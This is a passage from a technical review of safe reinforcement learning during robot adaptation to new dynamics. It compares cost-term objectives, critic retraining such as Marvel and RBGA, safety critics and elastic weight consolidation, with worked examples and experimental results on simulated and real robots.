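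As a remedy, Coursey and colleagues suggest using a replay buffer to keep hazardous states in the training data. Lipton and colleagues tried a version of this by sampling catastrophes more often, but it did no better than the ordinary DQN. Adding a separate network to predict whether a catastrophe was near worked better. This network learned from a permanent store of the states leading up to past catastrophes, and its prediction reduced the value of approaching them. In the hill game, every agent trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs. In the submarine game Seaquest, the method raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

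The stored states must also begin early enough for the agent to avoid the collision. When Lipton and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, some runs failed because the warning came only in the last five moves before the pole fell, too late to prevent the fall. An adaptation that rehearses only the collision could fail for the same reason.

### When the cost estimate is out of date

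A cost critic's predictions reflect the dynamics in its training data. If lower friction makes a robot arm overshoot a joint limit, the critic will still predict a low cost for that motion until it has trained on enough new data.

In the two-action example, suppose the cost term stays in the objective with a multiplier of 3, but the critic estimates the shortcut's extra cost as 0.5 instead of 1. The shortcut's net advantage is then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the policy still moves toward it, and its probability reaches one half after about 50 units instead of 12.4. Raising the multiplier above 4 would prevent this. But if the critic estimates the extra cost as −0.2, wrongly ranking the shortcut as the less costly action, a larger multiplier increases the shortcut's net advantage.

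Critics can be this wrong in practice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, trained policies on recorded data and then fine-tuned them by live interaction. They compared the cost critic's ranking of actions with their ranking by actual cost, on a scale from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for complete reversal. On actions from the recorded data, the score was 0.17 for a simulated ball moving in a circle and −0.43 for a simulated car driving straight. The scores were low partly because training on recorded data was designed to inflate the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, and partly because most recorded steps had no cost, so the critic learned to predict almost none.

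Fine-tuning directly from these critics caused violations in some tasks and excessive caution in others, even though the objective included cost throughout. With a cost limit of 20, the cost for a car driving in a circle rose from 14 to 71 after 100 updates and was still 24 after 500. A running robot's cost rose from 17 to 181 before falling to 15. The ball's cost fell from 11 to 0, but its reward dropped from 166 to 55.

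Chen and colleagues propose retraining both the cost critic and the reward critic on the recorded data before fine-tuning, without the artificial penalties. They combine this with a multiplier that reacts faster. The ranking scores rose to 0.83 and 0.49, and at the same early checkpoints the car and the running robot each had a cost of about 19. Correcting the reward critic also contributed to the improvement. In the ball task, final reward was 64 after correcting only the cost critic, 365 after correcting only the reward critic, and 511 after correcting both.

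These experiments changed the source of the data but not the dynamics, so they are only indirect evidence about adaptation. After the dynamics change, the critic also needs data from the new system, because it would relearn the old consequences if it were retrained on old recordings. Zhou and colleagues similarly advise reassessing old safety labels under current dynamics and sensing conditions. The danger is probably greater with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm Chen and colleagues used for fine-tuning, because it adjusts the policy toward whatever actions the critics assign high values. PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, relies partly on newly measured costs.

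The multiplier can be out of date too. For the ball task, one method of training on recorded data ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while live fine-tuning needed about 0.65. Carrying over the larger number would prevent almost any exploration. Starting from zero led to substantial violations before the multiplier had grown large enough. In the two-action example, the multiplier has to pass 2 before the cost term outweighs the reward. If it starts at zero, with a step size of 0.01 and a cost 10 above budget, it takes 20 updates to reach 2.

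*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) recommends adjusting the multiplier on cost using the cost measured in each episode instead of the critic's predictions. Otherwise a biased critic would distort both the multiplier and the direction of the policy's updates. Using measured costs keeps the critic's bias out of the multiplier's updates, but it can't correct a critic that ranks actions in the wrong order.

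### Telling the causes apart

The three causes can act together. If the prior policy takes the shortcut 0.1% of the time, reward-only training needs about 506 units to raise that rate to 50%, but only 12.4 more units if learning elsewhere happens to raise it to 5% first. Restoring the cost term and rehearsing hazardous states may therefore both be necessary.

The direction of the change helps distinguish a missing cost term from interference. Without a cost term, behavior moves consistently toward whatever earns more reward. Interference can make a policy more cautious in one state and less cautious in another. A stale critic leaves a gap between predicted and measured cost, which should shrink as the critic learns from new data.

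| Cause | Observable sign | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The objective has no effective cost term | Cost and reward rise together, slowly and then quickly, where the shortcut pays; changing the cost weight has no effect on the updates | Put cost back into the objective and confirm that it changes the gradient |
| Learning elsewhere alters shared weights | Unsafe actions return in rarely visited states, even with a cost term that outweighs any reward for the shortcut; the drift stops when learning is off | Rehearse hazardous states and those leading up to them, or penalize changes to the earlier behavior there |
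| The cost critic or multiplier is out of date | Predicted and measured costs disagree; the policy breaks the limit or becomes too cautious although the objective includes cost | Retrain the critic on data from the new system before updating the policy, and set the multiplier from measured cost |

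## Keeping the cost signal during adaptation

The most direct way to preserve a constraint is to keep its cost in the objective while the policy adapts. Josifovski and colleagues tested this on their KUKA arm, along with whether EWC, which penalizes weight changes, could protect the constraint without a cost signal.

### The robot-arm experiment

After training the policy in randomized simulation, the team adapted it both in a simulator matched to the real arm and on the arm itself. For each target, they used 100 episodes, split into ten updates of ten episodes each, and they used five random seeds. They tested four versions of the adaptation, with and without cost in the updates and with and without EWC. The baseline was the frozen policy.

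| Objective | EWC off | EWC on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward rose, but the arm overshot targets and hit joint limits | Reward rose, but the arm overshot targets and hit joint limits |
| Reward with cost | Average cost stayed within the limit | Average cost stayed within the limit |

Whether the arm respected its limits depended on the cost term, not on EWC. This is the result expected from the two-action example. A penalty on weight changes can slow the move toward a fast approach or stop it partway, but the fast approach still earns more reward.

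Josifovski and colleagues tested EWC at only one penalty strength, so their result rules out only that setting. A stronger penalty might have kept the arm off its limits.

They included EWC for a different reason, to stop the arm from forgetting the general policy it had learned in randomized simulation. Forgetting that policy would matter if the joints changed again after adaptation, but the team tested only on the new system, so EWC's effect on retention is unknown.

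In a second task, grasping an object, success on the real robot rose from 20% to 60% over five seeds. The gain is large, but one policy that went from never succeeding to always succeeding would account for half of it. The success rate also does not measure cost, since a robot can hit the table on the way and still grasp the object.

The reaching result is convincing for the case tested, because the same contrast appeared with and without EWC, but that case was easy. Only two joints moved, the arm could avoid the cost by slowing down, and measuring the cost took no extra sensor because the controller already reads the joint angles. The results appear mostly as plots, so it is hard to tell how much margin the runs with the cost signal had left or how much the seeds differed.

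The real arm's stiffness and damping also lay within the simulator's range, so adaptation meant specializing in conditions already covered in training, though possibly in only a few episodes. If the simulator sampled stiffness uniformly between 10 and 1,000, only about 1% of the 12,800 training episodes had a value between 10 and 20. A worn gear or a missing leg unlike anything in the simulated episodes would still be a harder test.

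### How the updates balance reward and cost

The runs with cost used projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO), a method from Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. PCRPO has no Lagrange multiplier. It sets a band around the budget $d$, from $d + h^-$ to $d + h^+$, where $h^-$ is negative and $h^+$ positive, and chooses each update according to where the measured cost falls. With a budget of 25 and margins of 5, the three stages are:

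| Measured cost | Update |
|---|---|
| Above 30 | Lower cost and ignore reward |
| 20 to 30 | Raise reward and lower cost together |
| Below 20 | Raise reward and ignore cost |

Within the band, the method needs one step that serves both aims. Let $g_r$ be the direction in which changing the weights raises reward fastest, and $g_c$ the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is 90 degrees or less, PCRPO takes their average. If it is larger, the gradients conflict, and a step along either one undoes some progress on the other. PCRPO then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other and averages what remains:

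$$g = \frac{1}{2}\left(g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r\right).$$

Suppose a policy has two weights, with $g_r = (2, 0)$ and $g_c = (-1, 1)$. Their plain average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is perpendicular to $g_c$, so a small step along it raises reward but leaves cost unchanged. The formula gives $(0.5, 1)$, which raises reward at the same rate and also lowers cost.

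When the reward and cost gradients conflict at an angle $\theta$, reward improves at a rate of $\frac{1}{2}\|g_r\|^2 \sin^2\theta$ and cost at a rate of $\frac{1}{2}\|g_c\|^2 \sin^2\theta$. Both rates shrink to zero as the gradients approach direct opposition. If a robot receives reward for speed and also incurs a cost for it, the gradients may be nearly opposed, and updates within the band would then barely change the policy.

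Gu and colleagues designed the band to stop the oscillation of an earlier method, CRPO, which trains on reward until cost exceeds the limit and then trains on cost alone. The band also suits adaptation. If new dynamics push the prior policy's cost well over the limit, the first updates only lower cost. In the lower half of the band, the updates reduce cost before any violation occurs. There is also no multiplier to carry over from earlier training.

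All of this depends on measuring cost accurately, which is difficult with ten episodes per update because a batch that small may contain no violations. The measured cost is then zero, and unless the band includes zero, that update trains the policy on reward alone. Averaging cost over several batches would reduce the problem but delay the response to a real increase.

In simulation, PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO at a lower cost, both for a walking robot and for a humanoid learning to stand up. Training on both tasks began with 640,000 steps that ignored cost to encourage exploration, which would be unacceptable on a physical machine. The walking robot's cost settled at the edge of the band when the margins were fixed at 20 on either side of the limit. When the margins gradually shrank to zero, cost settled at the limit and reward remained good. These policies learned from scratch under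 fixed dynamics, so the arm study is better evidence on adaptation.

### When a safe policy becomes too cautious

Including cost in the objective can also cause the opposite failure, in which the policy keeps cost low but loses reward. During direct fine-tuning, the ball that Chen and colleagues had trained to roll in a circle lost most of its reward as its cost fell to zero. After 500 updates, reward had recovered to 177, barely above the initial 166. A policy trained from scratch had reached 242 by then, so starting from a safe policy and its critics had become a handicap.

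Chen and colleagues attribute the caution to the cost critic, which predicted almost no cost for familiar actions and overestimated the cost of unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning then favored familiar actions even when an unfamiliar one would have earned more reward within the cost limit.

The same pessimism partly affected the reward critic. When it estimated future reward, it counted only next actions whose predicted cost was below a threshold. An inflated cost estimate for an unfamiliar action could therefore make the critic leave out the reward that action would lead to.

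Suppose a familiar action leads to a total reward of 10 and no cost. An unfamiliar action would really lead to a reward of 15 and a cost of 3, but the critics predict 9 and 30. With a multiplier of 0.65, the policy compares reward minus 0.65 times cost:

| Estimates in use | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics uncorrected | 10 | −10.5 |
| Only cost corrected | 10 | 7.05 |
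| Only reward corrected | 10 | −4.5 |
| Both corrected | 10 | 13.05 |

Lowering the multiplier, even to zero, would not be enough, because the uncorrected reward estimates are still 10 and 9 and the policy keeps choosing the familiar action. With the multiplier at zero, correcting the reward critic alone would work, because the estimates become 10 and 15. The multiplier falls toward zero when a policy is far below its cost limit, which may explain why correcting only the reward critic helped much more in the ball task than correcting only the cost critic.

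Marvel is Chen and colleagues' name for their remedy, which combines retrained critics with a faster-reacting multiplier. The retraining, called value pre-alignment, takes place before fine-tuning and holds the policy $\pi_0$ fixed. For each recorded step, with cost $c$ and next state $s'$, it moves the cost estimate $Q_C(s,a)$ toward

$$c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_0}\big[Q_C(s', a') - \alpha_c \log \pi_0(a' \mid s')\big].$$

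This target is the cost just incurred plus the discounted cost predicted for the policy's next action. The logarithm term, weighted by a small number $\alpha_c$, raises the estimate where the policy is uncertain. The reward critic's target has the same form, with reward in place of cost and a larger weight on the logarithm, which encourages more exploration of uncertain actions during fine-tuning. In the ball task, adding the logarithm terms raised final reward from 511 to 604, with cost still just under the limit.

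A theorem in the paper bounds the error that remains after $K$ rounds of retraining:

$$\text{error}_K \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{M\epsilon}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K\, \text{error}_0.$$

Here $M$ limits how much more often the policy takes any action in a given state than that action appears there in the recorded data, and $\epsilon$ reflects the limited data and the network's imperfect fit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds reduce the original error to 1% of its size. More rounds do not shrink the first term, which is large if the policy often visits states with little recorded data.

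The measurements are consistent with this. From randomly chosen starting points, which may lie outside the data, retraining raised the ranking score for the ball's predicted cost from −0.25 to 0.36. For the car driving straight, it raised the cost score only from −0.24 to 0.13 and the score for predicted reward from −0.11 to about zero. Both cost scores were much higher on recorded actions after the same retraining.

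Marvel ended with much more reward than direct fine-tuning on most tasks. Each cell below gives reward and then cost, averaged over five seeds. The cost limit was 20. The last two tasks had 4,000 updates and the others had 500.

| Simulated task | Before fine-tuning | Direct fine-tuning | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 166 / 11 | 177 / 18.5 | 604 / 19.8 |
| Ball, straight | 262 / 3 | 132 / 23.0 | 307 / 5.5 |
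| Car, circle | 265 / 14 | 142 / 24.1 | 341 / 19.5 |
| Car, straight | 544 / 72 | 391 / 16.9 | 548 / 18.2 |
| Running robot | 113 / 17 | 974 / 15.4 | 1,545 / 20.0 |
| Four-legged robot, circle | 4 / 39 | 1.3 / 0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |

The car driving straight is the most relevant case for someone facing a transfer gap. Its policy started with a cost more than three times the limit, and Marvel brought the cost down without losing reward. But training from scratch did slightly better than Marvel on the straight ball task, and a method that switches between an old and a new policy earned more reward with the four-legged robot.

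Marvel is also fast by the standards of the field. Chen and colleagues report that it needed 120,000 steps of live experience for the ball task, compared with 1.5 million for a standard implementation that learns from scratch. In some tasks, however, cost spiked at the start of fine-tuning before falling, which would be a serious drawback on hardware.

None of these experiments changed the dynamics. An engineer whose robot has a worn joint could still use value pre-alignment to remove artificial pessimism, but the critic would need data from that joint.

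### Reusing the old critics or starting new ones

Discarding the old critics avoids their bias. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains only a policy on recorded data and starts a new reward critic when live training begins. Throughout fine-tuning, the new critic's estimates were closer to the true values than those of a reused critic, which kept much of its pessimism. The experiments had no cost signal, but a cost critic learns by the same kind of update.

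Chen and colleagues found the opposite. When they replaced the old critics with untrained ones before value pre-alignment, the ball task ended with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51. The two results are compatible because a new critic needs enough suitable data before it is used to update the policy, and the untrained critics in the ball task had only a limited number of training steps on recorded data before that point.

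*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old policy as a fixed guide so that it doesn't have to rely on a new critic at first. Meanwhile, a separate policy and new cost critics learn from live experience. At each step in the guided part of an episode, both policies propose an action, and the method compares each proposal's predicted cost with the budget left in that episode.

Suppose the budget is 30 and the robot has used 22, leaving 8. The predicted remaining cost is 7 for the guide's action and 6.5 for the new policy's action. The guide acts because its prediction is within the remaining budget and at most 1 higher than the new policy's. If the guide's prediction were 7.8, the new policy would act instead, because the difference would be 1.3. If neither prediction is within the remaining budget, the robot takes the action with the lower one. The guide's share of each episode shrinks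 during training, and after 40,000 of the 100,000 updates the new policy acts alone.

In four simulated tasks in which two robotic hands pass or throw an object, this method kept cost near the limit and earned more reward than direct fine-tuning. Without the budget check, cost took longer to come within the limit. Like Marvel, the method needs far more data than a short hardware trial provides. It collects 500,000 steps before its first update, while the KUKA arm had at most 10,000 steps of adaptation per target. Yu and colleagues ran a policy on a real arm and hand, but they trained it entirely in simulation and did not adapt it on the hardware.

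For a few hundred episodes on a real machine, reusing the old critics and correcting them is probably more practical. Discarding them makes more sense if a matched simulator can supply the data. Both approaches require care with unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues found that value pre-alignment overestimated such actions, which they welcomed because it encouraged exploration. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) warns that the same overestimation can misdirect the policy, and adds a term that limits how far updates can move it from a reference policy. That work also concerns reward alone. The risk is greater with a cost limit, because an overestimated action may also be dangerous.

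### When the robot cannot measure cost

Sometimes a robot has no sensor for the event that the constraint limits, as with the tilt of the coffee mug. The engineer can substitute a related quantity that the robot measures, use a critic trained in simulation, or leave a larger safety margin.

Motor current or joint torque could serve as a proxy cost for collisions, since both tend to jump when an arm hits something. A good proxy may be easier to learn from than the original cost. In the two-handed tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced a binary cost with a continuous one, while keeping the same definition of unsafe. A cost that changes gradually near a limit can give the policy information about the limit even in episodes without a violation, which helps when each update uses only ten episodes. The budget has to change too, because 25 units of a continuous cost no longer mean 25 unsafe steps.

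Fine-tuning can shift the harm to events that the proxy misses. Suppose an arm makes ten unwanted contacts per episode under the prior policy and its torque sensor detects seven, so the proxy budget is set at seven. After adaptation, the arm may make seven hard contacts and fifteen soft ones that the sensor never registers, and its measured cost will still be seven. The proxy therefore needs to be checked against video or human inspection after adaptation as well as before, because the adapted policy may make different kinds of mistakes.

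A cruder substitute is a single safety score for each trial, which a person watching the robot could supply. *SafeAPT* (2022) adapts simulation-trained policies using one reward and one safety score per trial, and requires every policy tried on the robot, not only the final one, to stay above a minimum safety score. Because a single score doesn't identify which action was unsafe, a method that trains a policy step by step would need many more trials to learn from it.

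**A critic trained in simulation.** A simulator can report events that the real robot cannot measure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used this to train a safety critic, which predicts the risk of a failure such as a fall. For a robot that has not yet failed, the prediction is

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' > t} \gamma_{\text{safe}}^{\,t'-t}\, I(s_{t'})\right],$$

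where $I$ is 1 in a failure state, which ends the episode, and 0 elsewhere. During fine-tuning, the robot considers several actions, discards those with a predicted risk above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the least risky one. The training objective also penalizes predicted risk, so the policy itself learns to propose safer actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 meters per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, while a robot without the safety critic fell about three times as often. They report that the method also worked when they raised the friction of the feet by 25%. This is direct evidence that a safety critic can still work after a modest change in dynamics, although every test was in simulation.

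The paper's safety guarantee is less useful here because it assumes that the critic predicts failure accurately and that the critic's training data cover every state and action encountered during fine-tuning. A critic that meets both conditions under the old dynamics can still make inaccurate predictions under the new ones.

The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ introduces another gap. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a fall that is certain to happen in seven steps has a predicted risk of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, so the filter allows the action. This is harmless if the robot can still recover on the next step, but not if it is already moving too fast to do so.

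The critic can also be too strict. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube further than in earlier training, it dropped the cube less often with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, but performed the task worse. Training the critic further on the new task reduced this pessimism for the four-legged robot and so improved its reward. This again requires a signal from the machine, though a label for each fall is much easier to obtain than a cost at every step. Training the critic across randomized dynamics may also help, provided their range includes the real machine's dynamics. A recovery controller that takes over near a hazard can use the same kind of prediction.

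The engineer can also train the prior policy to a stricter budget than the real one. In the worked example, the transfer gap was 12 and the real budget 25, so a budget of 13 in simulation would be strict enough only if the gap did not grow. As and colleagues show that the excess cost on the real system depends on the policy as well as on the mismatch in dynamics. A policy trained to a budget of 13 will move differently, so the gap may change. Finding the original gap also required measuring cost under the new dynamics at least once.

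If adaptation on the robot uses reward alone, starting with a margin only delays the loss of avoidance. A tighter budget is more useful when adaptation takes place in simulation. The engineer can adjust the simulator to match the worn machine, as Josifovski and colleagues matched theirs to the arm's torques, and fine-tune there with cost included and some margin for the remaining mismatch. The cost signal is then available throughout adaptation, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulator matches the machine.

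*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) uses torque as a proxy for the hazard and limits it tightly. A robot in a new environment starts with low torque and may use more only after it has shown that it operates safely. Low torque reduces the force of most collisions, and the motors can enforce the limit without measuring collisions. But low torque also changes the dynamics, since a weaker motor brakes less sharply, so good behavior at low torque doesn't guarantee good behavior at full torque. Someone also has to check that the robot has been safe before raising the limit, which still requires measuring the real hazard at least occasionally.

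## Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old behavior by penalizing changes to weights, more heavily for weights that mattered more to the old task. It needs no stored experience during adaptation, which is useful when a machine can't return to its old conditions. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for networks that learn several tasks in a row. They compared the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value.

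### From squared gradients to a penalty

To apply EWC to a policy, an engineer first saves a copy of the prior policy's weights, $\theta^*$. She then runs that policy under the old dynamics and records $N$ pairs of states and actions. For each pair, software computes how fast the log probability of the action changes with each weight. It squares these gradients and averages them:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\theta^*}(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

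The result estimates the weight's Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change the policy's action probabilities. During adaptation, the engineer adds a penalty to the loss that training minimizes:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (It is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier, which has the same symbol.)

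Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive this form from Bayes' rule, using the distribution over weights inferred from the old data as the prior for the new task. They approximate that prior with a separate bell curve for each weight, centered on $\theta^*_i$ and narrower where $F_i$ is larger. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives the penalty.

For a policy, the EWC penalty can also be read as an estimate of how much the action probabilities have changed. When the weights change slightly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the recorded states, is about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j$, where $\delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ and $F_{ij}$ is the average product of the gradients for weights $i$ and $j$. EWC keeps only the terms with $i = j$, so it penalizes two weight changes too much when their effects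 cancel and too little when their effects reinforce each other.

Some controllers output a single action with no probabilities. *Continual Uncertainty Learning for Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) treats this output as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, which is a common workaround. A weight's importance is then the average squared change in the output per unit change in the weight, divided by $\sigma^2$.

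Suppose a policy has two weights with importances $F_1 = 0.2$ and $F_2 = 0.002$. Under the new dynamics, reward improves as the sum of the two weights rises by 1, and it doesn't matter which weight supplies the rise. With $\lambda = 10$, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \delta_1 - \delta_2)^2 + \tfrac{10}{2}\left(0.2\,\delta_1^2 + 0.002\,\delta_2^2\right).$$

The minimum is at $\delta_1 = 0.01$ and $\delta_2 = 0.97$. The second weight is free to move and makes nearly all of the useful change, while the first barely moves. If both weights had the average importance of 0.101, each would move by 0.33, so the policy would make only two thirds of the useful change and would disturb the important weight far more. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem in networks that classified handwritten digits. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but prevented the networks from learning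 the new task properly, whereas EWC reduced forgetting and still let them learn it.

### Why ordinary rollouts can miss the weights that matter near hazards

A weight with an importance of 0.002 may be unimportant, or it may matter only near a hazard. Suppose one weight controls a choice that the robot makes at every step, and another controls whether it steps off a ledge. For a choice between two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the Fisher information of the log-odds is $p(1-p)$. If the first choice has $p = 0.28$, its weight has an importance of about 0.2. At the ledge, the robot steps off 5% of the time, so $p(1-p) = 0.0475$. If only 4% of recorded steps are at the ledge, the second weight's importance, averaged over all recorded steps, is 0.0019.

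The ledge weight has low importance partly because the robot is rarely at the ledge and partly because the policy gives one action a high probability there. Raising the probability of stepping off from 5% to 50% means increasing the log-odds by 2.94. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty for that change is 0.08, while the penalty for an equal change in the everyday weight is 8.7.

This problem gets worse as the prior policy gets better at avoidance. If the prior policy steps off only 0.1% of the time, the penalty for raising that to 50% is about 0.01. The Fisher estimate is correct for very small changes, since a slight shift in the log-odds hardly affects a probability near zero, but it doesn't account for the large changes that fine-tuning can make.

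*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) describes the confidence problem in image classifiers. When a network assigns a probability near 1 to the correct class, the gradients vanish, and EWC assigns little importance to the weights that produced the correct answer. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) traces the problem to the size of each example's gradient and divides that size out. In the ledge example, this would change the two importances from 0.2 and 0.0019 to 1 and 0.04, so the ratio would fall from about 100 to 25. Wiest's correction removes the effect of confidence but not that of rare visits, and it raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2 percentage points over ordinary EWC. Neither paper tested a reinforcement learning policy, so the benefit for hazard avoidance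 is a conjecture.

An engineer can deal with rare visits by starting some recorded episodes just before known hazards. The policy should also sample its actions while she collects this data, even though it should not sample them during evaluation. If the robot always takes its most probable action at the ledge, the squared gradient there is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, one nineteenth of the correct value.

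A weight can matter despite a low importance estimate, even in a task without hazards. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher information did less damage than noise applied equally to every weight, so the estimate was informative. But noise confined to changes that the estimate predicted would have no effect did as much damage as noise concentrated on the less important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

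### Robots that lose and regain limbs

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, tested EWC, already a standard method for continual learning, on simulated robots with a speed limit. The robots were HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and Ant, which has four legs. They alternated between damage and repair over eight periods of a million steps each. HalfCheetah lost its front or back leg, and Ant lost both front or both back legs. Reward rose with forward speed, and each step above the limit had a cost of 1. The limit was 3.21 meters per second for HalfCheetah and 2.62 for Ant.

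The team deliberately chose severe damage. With milder changes, such as in mass or friction, one policy could learn to handle every condition, so the team saw no need for a continual learning method. A worn joint may be closer to these milder changes than to a missing leg.

Safe EWC, the method they proposed, combines PPO and EWC with a changed reward:

$$r_{\text{safe}} = r - 5C.$$

The weight of 5 came from dividing the largest reward that PPO with EWC had achieved by its largest cost. In HalfCheetah, the reward per step is roughly the speed in meters per second, so with this weight a robot would have to exceed 8.2 meters per second, which is unrealistically fast, to earn more than it could at the speed limit.

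In a larger study in 2026, Coursey and colleagues added cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC). It leaves the reward alone and instead reduces the importance that comes from costly samples:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+c_n}\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\theta^*}(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

When computing each weight's importance, CF-EWC counts a step above the speed limit half as much as a step below it. The aim is to let weights behind unsafe behavior change freely while protecting those behind safe behavior. However, the training objective still has no cost term, so nothing steers the freed weights toward safer behavior. If a policy speeds at every step, CF-EWC halves every weight's importance, which is the same as halving $\lambda$.

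The HalfCheetah results below are averages over five seeds and the robot's three conditions. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a condition returns, as a fraction of the reward gained in training. Total cost is the sum of the costs logged during training divided by the number of visits to each condition, so it isn't comparable with the budget of 25 per episode.

| Method | Cost in the objective | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
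|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368.4 |
| PPO with EWC | No | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,422.6 |
| CF-EWC | No | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,293.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 1,554 | 0.284 | 830.6 |
| CPO | Yes | 1,536 | 0.588 | 495.5 |
| Safe EWC | Yes | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393.1 |

The three methods without a cost term had at least seven times the total cost of those with one. Adding EWC to PPO made little difference. It lowered the cost from 7,368 to 6,423, a small drop compared with the standard deviations of about 2,800 and 3,500, and on Ant it raised the cost from 9,181 to 11,062.

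EWC was protecting the weights of a policy that ran as fast as it could, so these high costs don't show that EWC fails to preserve a learned constraint. A direct test would be to train a policy with a cost term, estimate its Fisher information and then fine-tune it on reward alone. Josifovski and colleagues did this with the robot arm that hit its joint limits with or without EWC.

Safe EWC's advantage over CPO on HalfCheetah is also uncertain. Safe EWC's mean cost was 393, with a standard deviation of 452 across seeds. With the robot intact, its cost was about half of CPO's (433 against 832), but with the front leg missing, its cost was much higher (359 against 39). The 2025 experiment had found the opposite for a missing front leg, with a cost of 17 for Safe EWC and 630 for CPO. The team had retuned both methods between the two experiments, so this comparison depends heavily on settings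 or on chance.

The Ant results favor Safe EWC more clearly. Its total cost was 312, compared with 886 for CPO, with almost the same final reward. Part of the cost gap comes from Safe EWC's slower learning. In the 2025 experiment, its robots moved too slowly to break the limit for roughly the first half of training, while the CPO robots learned to run much sooner. The CPO figures for Ant are identical in the two papers, so the later paper isn't independent confirmation.

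Neither study tested PPO with the changed reward but without EWC, so we can't tell whether EWC contributed to Safe EWC's low cost. Safe EWC's low forgetting doesn't show that EWC helped either, because on Ant, PPO-Lagrangian forgot less without any EWC penalty (0.001 against 0.051). CPO's score of 0.303 on Ant may therefore be due to CPO itself. Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO learned each condition faster and so had more to forget.

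Moving Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the loss raised total cost to the level of PPO with EWC, probably because the penalty had no gradient in the loss. This result isn't evidence against cost terms in the loss that do have a gradient. PPO-Lagrangian's cost term, for example, has one because it multiplies an action's estimated extra cost by the change in its probability.

### The coffee mug

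In the coffee-mug test, Coursey and colleagues trained the arm for two million steps on each visit to the faucet, button and drawer tasks. The mug stood between the arm and its goal, and each step the mug spent lying on its side added a cost of 90.

Averaged over the tasks, Safe EWC's total cost was 25,014 and CPO's was 68,818. However, Safe EWC completed the task in only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO.

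| Task | CPO success | CPO cost | Safe EWC success | Safe EWC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faucet | 65% | 106,108 | 3% | 16,750 |
| Button | 100% | 8,388 | 39% | 42,172 |
| Drawer | 90% | 91,957 | 0% | 16,121 |

Safe EWC had a lower cost than CPO only on the two tasks it almost never completed. An arm that stays away from the drawer is unlikely to knock over a mug in front of it. On the button task, where Safe EWC succeeded fairly often, its cost was five times CPO's.

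The cost weight probably explains much of the failure. The team kept the value of 5 calculated for the running robots. With that weight, a fallen mug takes 450 off the reward at every step until the arm rights it, which could easily make approaching the goal not worth the risk. Ray and colleagues describe this difficulty with fixed penalties. EWC is probably not the cause, because PPO with EWC completed 88% of attempts. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty automatically, completed only 12%, so the task is also hard to complete under this constraint.

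Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot its constraint. The better evidence for this is the jump in cost when the arm returned to the button task, since the first jump may have been only a transfer gap. Even so, it is unclear what the policy forgot. The goal, the reward and the objects on the table change between tasks, so the arm has to make different movements. CPO also lost much of its task skill between visits. Its success rate had fallen by 81 percentage points when it returned to the drawer and by 24 points when it returned to the button. An arm that has lost the skill of reaching the button may knock over the mug through clumsy movement, even if it still steers around mugs on its other tasks. Safe EWC's cost didn't jump, but its policy had less skill to lose.

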